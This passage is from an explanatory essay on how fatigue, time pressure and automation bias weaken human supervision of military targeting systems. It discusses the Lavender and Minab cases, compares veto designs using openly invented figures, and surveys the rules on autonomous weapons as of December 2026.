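Tired supervisors will probably do worse, because accepting a recommendation takes one press of a button, whereas rejecting it means looking for evidence, forming a separate view and perhaps defending it to a superior. The sleepless naval cadets foresaw almost a third fewer moral problems than rested ones, and a supervisor needs that ability to notice what a machine has left out. An army would also rely on the machine most when its people were exhausted, which is when their supervision might be weakest.

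*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids in states of sleep loss* (2011), by Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, reports the most direct experiment on this question. Each participant supervised a simulated control system with the help of software that diagnosed faults, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. At night they checked the software's diagnoses more carefully and were less prone to automation bias. They seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated by concentrating on the main task. But they did worse on a secondary task, and were at greater risk of performing badly when they had to go back to working without the software.

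This is encouraging, but a supervisor in combat may have no attention to spare. The participants could neglect the secondary task because it mattered less, whereas a platoon leader's other tasks include keeping her soldiers alive. The participants were also awake for only twenty hours, less than many soldiers endure, and were not under fire. No comparable experiment has tested sleep-deprived soldiers' decisions to fire.

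Time pressure harms performance more consistently. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. The shorter deadline made people less accurate when they worked without help or when software gave its advice before they had looked, but not when the advice came afterward. In both of the paper's experiments, the human and the software together mostly did worse than the software alone would have, because people overruled it in the wrong cases.

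Asking the human first is therefore sensible but not enough. Holbrook's participants also answered before they heard from the robot, and the robot still persuaded most of them to change their answers. Rieger and Manzey's software, by contrast, usually gave good advice. A supervisor has to know when to reject the machine's advice as well as when to accept it, and during a battle she rarely learns which of her past choices were right.

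Some systems are too fast for the supervisor's fatigue to matter. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, notes that the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome may allow human control, but that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, and being well rested would not have given them more time.

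### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the testimony of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in *'Lavender'*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers described a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

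According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. They said the army then let them use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly making sure the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping his approval.

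If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The officers said the system sometimes confused militants with police officers, rescue workers, relatives, men who shared a militant's name, or people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Checking the target's sex would have exposed few of these mistakes. The list was short enough to allow longer reviews, but the army would have had to attack more slowly or assign more people. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, which twenty officers working twelve hours a day could finish in 26 days.

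One of the officers made the same argument as Arkin. He said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier.

He compared the machine with a grieving soldier, but grieving people remained in charge of the machine. Officers told Abraham that in those weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, a number that none of them remembered from earlier wars. The software did not set that limit. Arkin's governor has a similar table of limits, which is an advantage if someone fills it in while calm. If commanders fill it in soon after a massacre, the machine will apply their limits without anger or hesitation, and the officer at the screen may find it easier to approve deaths that would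 have troubled him if he had selected the victims himself.

The army disputed most of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful and assess the expected civilian harm in each case. Part of the disagreement is over wording, since a database that ranks people by suspicion does much of what the officers described. But the two sides also disagree about how targets were checked, which is a question of fact. The six officers' similar accounts are hard to dismiss, but outsiders cannot tell how common 20-second reviews were without the army's records.

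If the officers are right, a human approved every strike, but the approval protected almost nobody. Conroy (2024) makes a related point in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, without naming Lavender. She argues that humans in the loop carefully planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars, and that the AI did exactly what they asked. Such work may also harm the people who do it. *Conscientious Centaurs*, on human-machine teams, warns of moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong.

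### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

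One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

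Palantir and the officials could both be right. If a database still lists a building as a military site years after it became a school, a program can retrieve the entry correctly and people can still be wrong to rely on it. The Aegis system on the Vincennes also worked properly. A supervisor who checked the school only against the same database would have found no discrepancy. To catch the error, she would have needed independent evidence, such as a recent photograph of the playground.

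The reported warnings matter more for human supervision than the stale data do. If they existed, somebody had the right information and the people who could have stopped the strike did not act on it. The pace of targeting may explain why. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at once and may prepare targets days ahead. No public evidence shows how tired the people who approved the strike were. Minab shows how a human check can fail, but until the Pentagon publishes its findings, it is unclear how much software, haste or fatigue was to blame.

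### Four ways to share the decision

A human and a machine deciding together may attack someone harmless, or they may fail to attack a real threat and let somebody else die. Designs differ in which error they reduce, and a good way to compare them is by what happens when a tired human does nothing.

Under a machine veto, the weapon fires only if the soldier decides to fire and the machine does not block her. This reduces wrongful attacks that come from fear, anger or exhaustion, and the machine's biases cannot lead it to kill anyone unless she shares them. The veto also means more missed threats, and a machine that wrongly blocks a shot may get the soldier killed.

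Under a human veto, the machine attacks unless a person stops it in time. Navies use this arrangement against incoming missiles because it misses fewer threats. But it reduces wrongful attacks only to the extent that the supervisor is awake, attentive and quick.

If the person and the machine must both agree, either can propose an attack but neither can carry it out alone. In theory, this protects harmless people just as well as a machine veto does, and either one can again prevent the attack by doing nothing. In practice, a person who sees the machine's recommendation first may simply approve it.

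The last design monitors the soldier and transfers the decision when it detects fatigue. It reduces both errors if a rested colleague takes over. If a machine takes over, the benefit depends on whether it makes fewer mistakes than the tired soldier in that place.

Some invented figures show how much these differences could matter. As in the earlier worked example, suppose the wrongful attack rate is 5% for tired soldiers, 2% for the machine and 1.5% for rested soldiers, measured here as a share of the harmless people each encounters. Suppose also that each misses 10% of real threats, and that the soldier's errors are unrelated to the machine's. An alert supervisor with a veto stops half of the machine's wrongful attacks and 5% of its correct ones. A tired supervisor stops 10% of the wrongful attacks and 1% of the correct ones. The fatigue detector flags 80% of tired soldiers.

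| Design | Attacks a harmless person | Misses a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| Tired soldier alone | 5% | 10% |
| Machine alone | 2% | 10% |
| Machine veto, or both must agree | 0.1% | 19% |
| Human veto, alert supervisor | 1% | 14.5% |
| Human veto, tired supervisor | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| Handover to a rested colleague | 2.2% | 10% |
| Handover to the machine | 2.6% | 10% |

The 0.1% is 5% of 2%, and it is too good to be true if the errors are related. For wrongful attack rates h and m and a correlation ρ, the earlier formula for two machines becomes

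hm + ρ√[h(1 − h)m(1 − m)].

If the soldier's and the machine's errors have a correlation of only 0.3, the rate at which both are wrong rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Both might misread the same blurred image or rely on the same outdated map. Automation bias adds to the correlation. If the soldier approves nine out of ten of the machine's wrongful recommendations, the rate is 1.8%, the same as for a tired supervisor with a veto. The machine is then acting almost alone, even though the rule requires both to agree.

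When the soldier and the machine must agree before firing, designers can protect that check by recording the soldier's answer before she sees the machine's and not letting her change a refusal into an approval. Holbrook's participants could not then have switched from refusing to fire to approving it. If the soldier and the machine disagreed, the team would hold fire or, if there was time, ask someone who had not heard either answer.

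A machine veto has a different weakness, because soldiers who count on it to stop their mistakes may check less carefully. Even if their wrongful attack rate rose from 5% to 20%, the combined rate would still be only 0.4%, provided the soldiers' errors and the machine's were unrelated. The missed threats are the harder problem, since soldiers will switch off a device they believe will get them killed. A veto limited to a few plain facts would block fewer legitimate shots. It could stop fire on a known friendly position, a listed hospital, or an aircraft climbing along a commercial route. Such a veto might have helped Ramos's platoon and the crew of the Vincennes, and it leaves the difficult judgement about the figure at the window to the soldier.

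Handing over to a rested colleague depends on someone noticing that the supervisor is tired, and people are poor at noticing their own fatigue. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, people who slept six hours a night or less for two weeks kept getting worse at tests of attention but reported feeling only slightly sleepier. A device that measured reaction times or drooping eyelids could detect fatigue better, but it would not detect that a wide-awake officer held a fixed false belief. The rested colleague also has to learn the situation before taking over, which may take longer than the emergency lasts.

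When no colleague can relieve a tired supervisor, the machine can take over a task less dangerous than deciding whether to fire. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes how the US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses its link to its operators. Similarly, an armed robot with an exhausted supervisor could withdraw and keep watching without firing.

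### The rules in December 2026

American policy permits all four designs. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), bans no type of autonomous weapon (War on the Rocks). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that clause does not specify how alert the person exercising the judgement must be.

The directive's wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Senate Armed Services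 Committee has put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If enacted, this would turn the Pentagon's policy into a law that it could not rewrite. Hegseth also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) describes the preparations for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

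Some military writers think people who debate the human's place in the loop focus on the wrong moment. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate judgement throughout an engagement instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. This could help with fatigue, because a commander could make the main decisions while rested, hours before the attack. But somebody would still have to notice any changes during those hours, since a closed school, for example, may fill with families.

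Rules about autonomous weapons may also not cover the systems in the two wartime cases. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets may fall outside it. CSIS wants the government to treat the whole chain of software between finding a target and striking it as a weapon system.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much stricter limits than the Pentagon. Its representative told Al-Monitor (2026) in August that it wants to ban only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to outlaw any autonomous weapon that can be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such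 a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire these weapons. It would limit where and how long other autonomous weapons operate, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervisors who can intervene in time.

That ban would rule out a robot that shoots people unless a supervisor stops it. It would allow a machine that can block a soldier's rifle from firing, because the soldier still selects the target. It would probably not cover Lavender, because the officers said a person approved each name, however briefly, before a strike.

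No treaty yet requires any of this. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules at the UN weapons convention's review conference in November 2026, JURIST reports, but the conference agreed only to have experts draft a text. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The draft that the experts had prepared by July already requires human judgement and control, but it does not ban targeting people, and an earlier clause that would have restricted autonomous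 weapons to inherently military objects, such as tanks and warships, has been removed.
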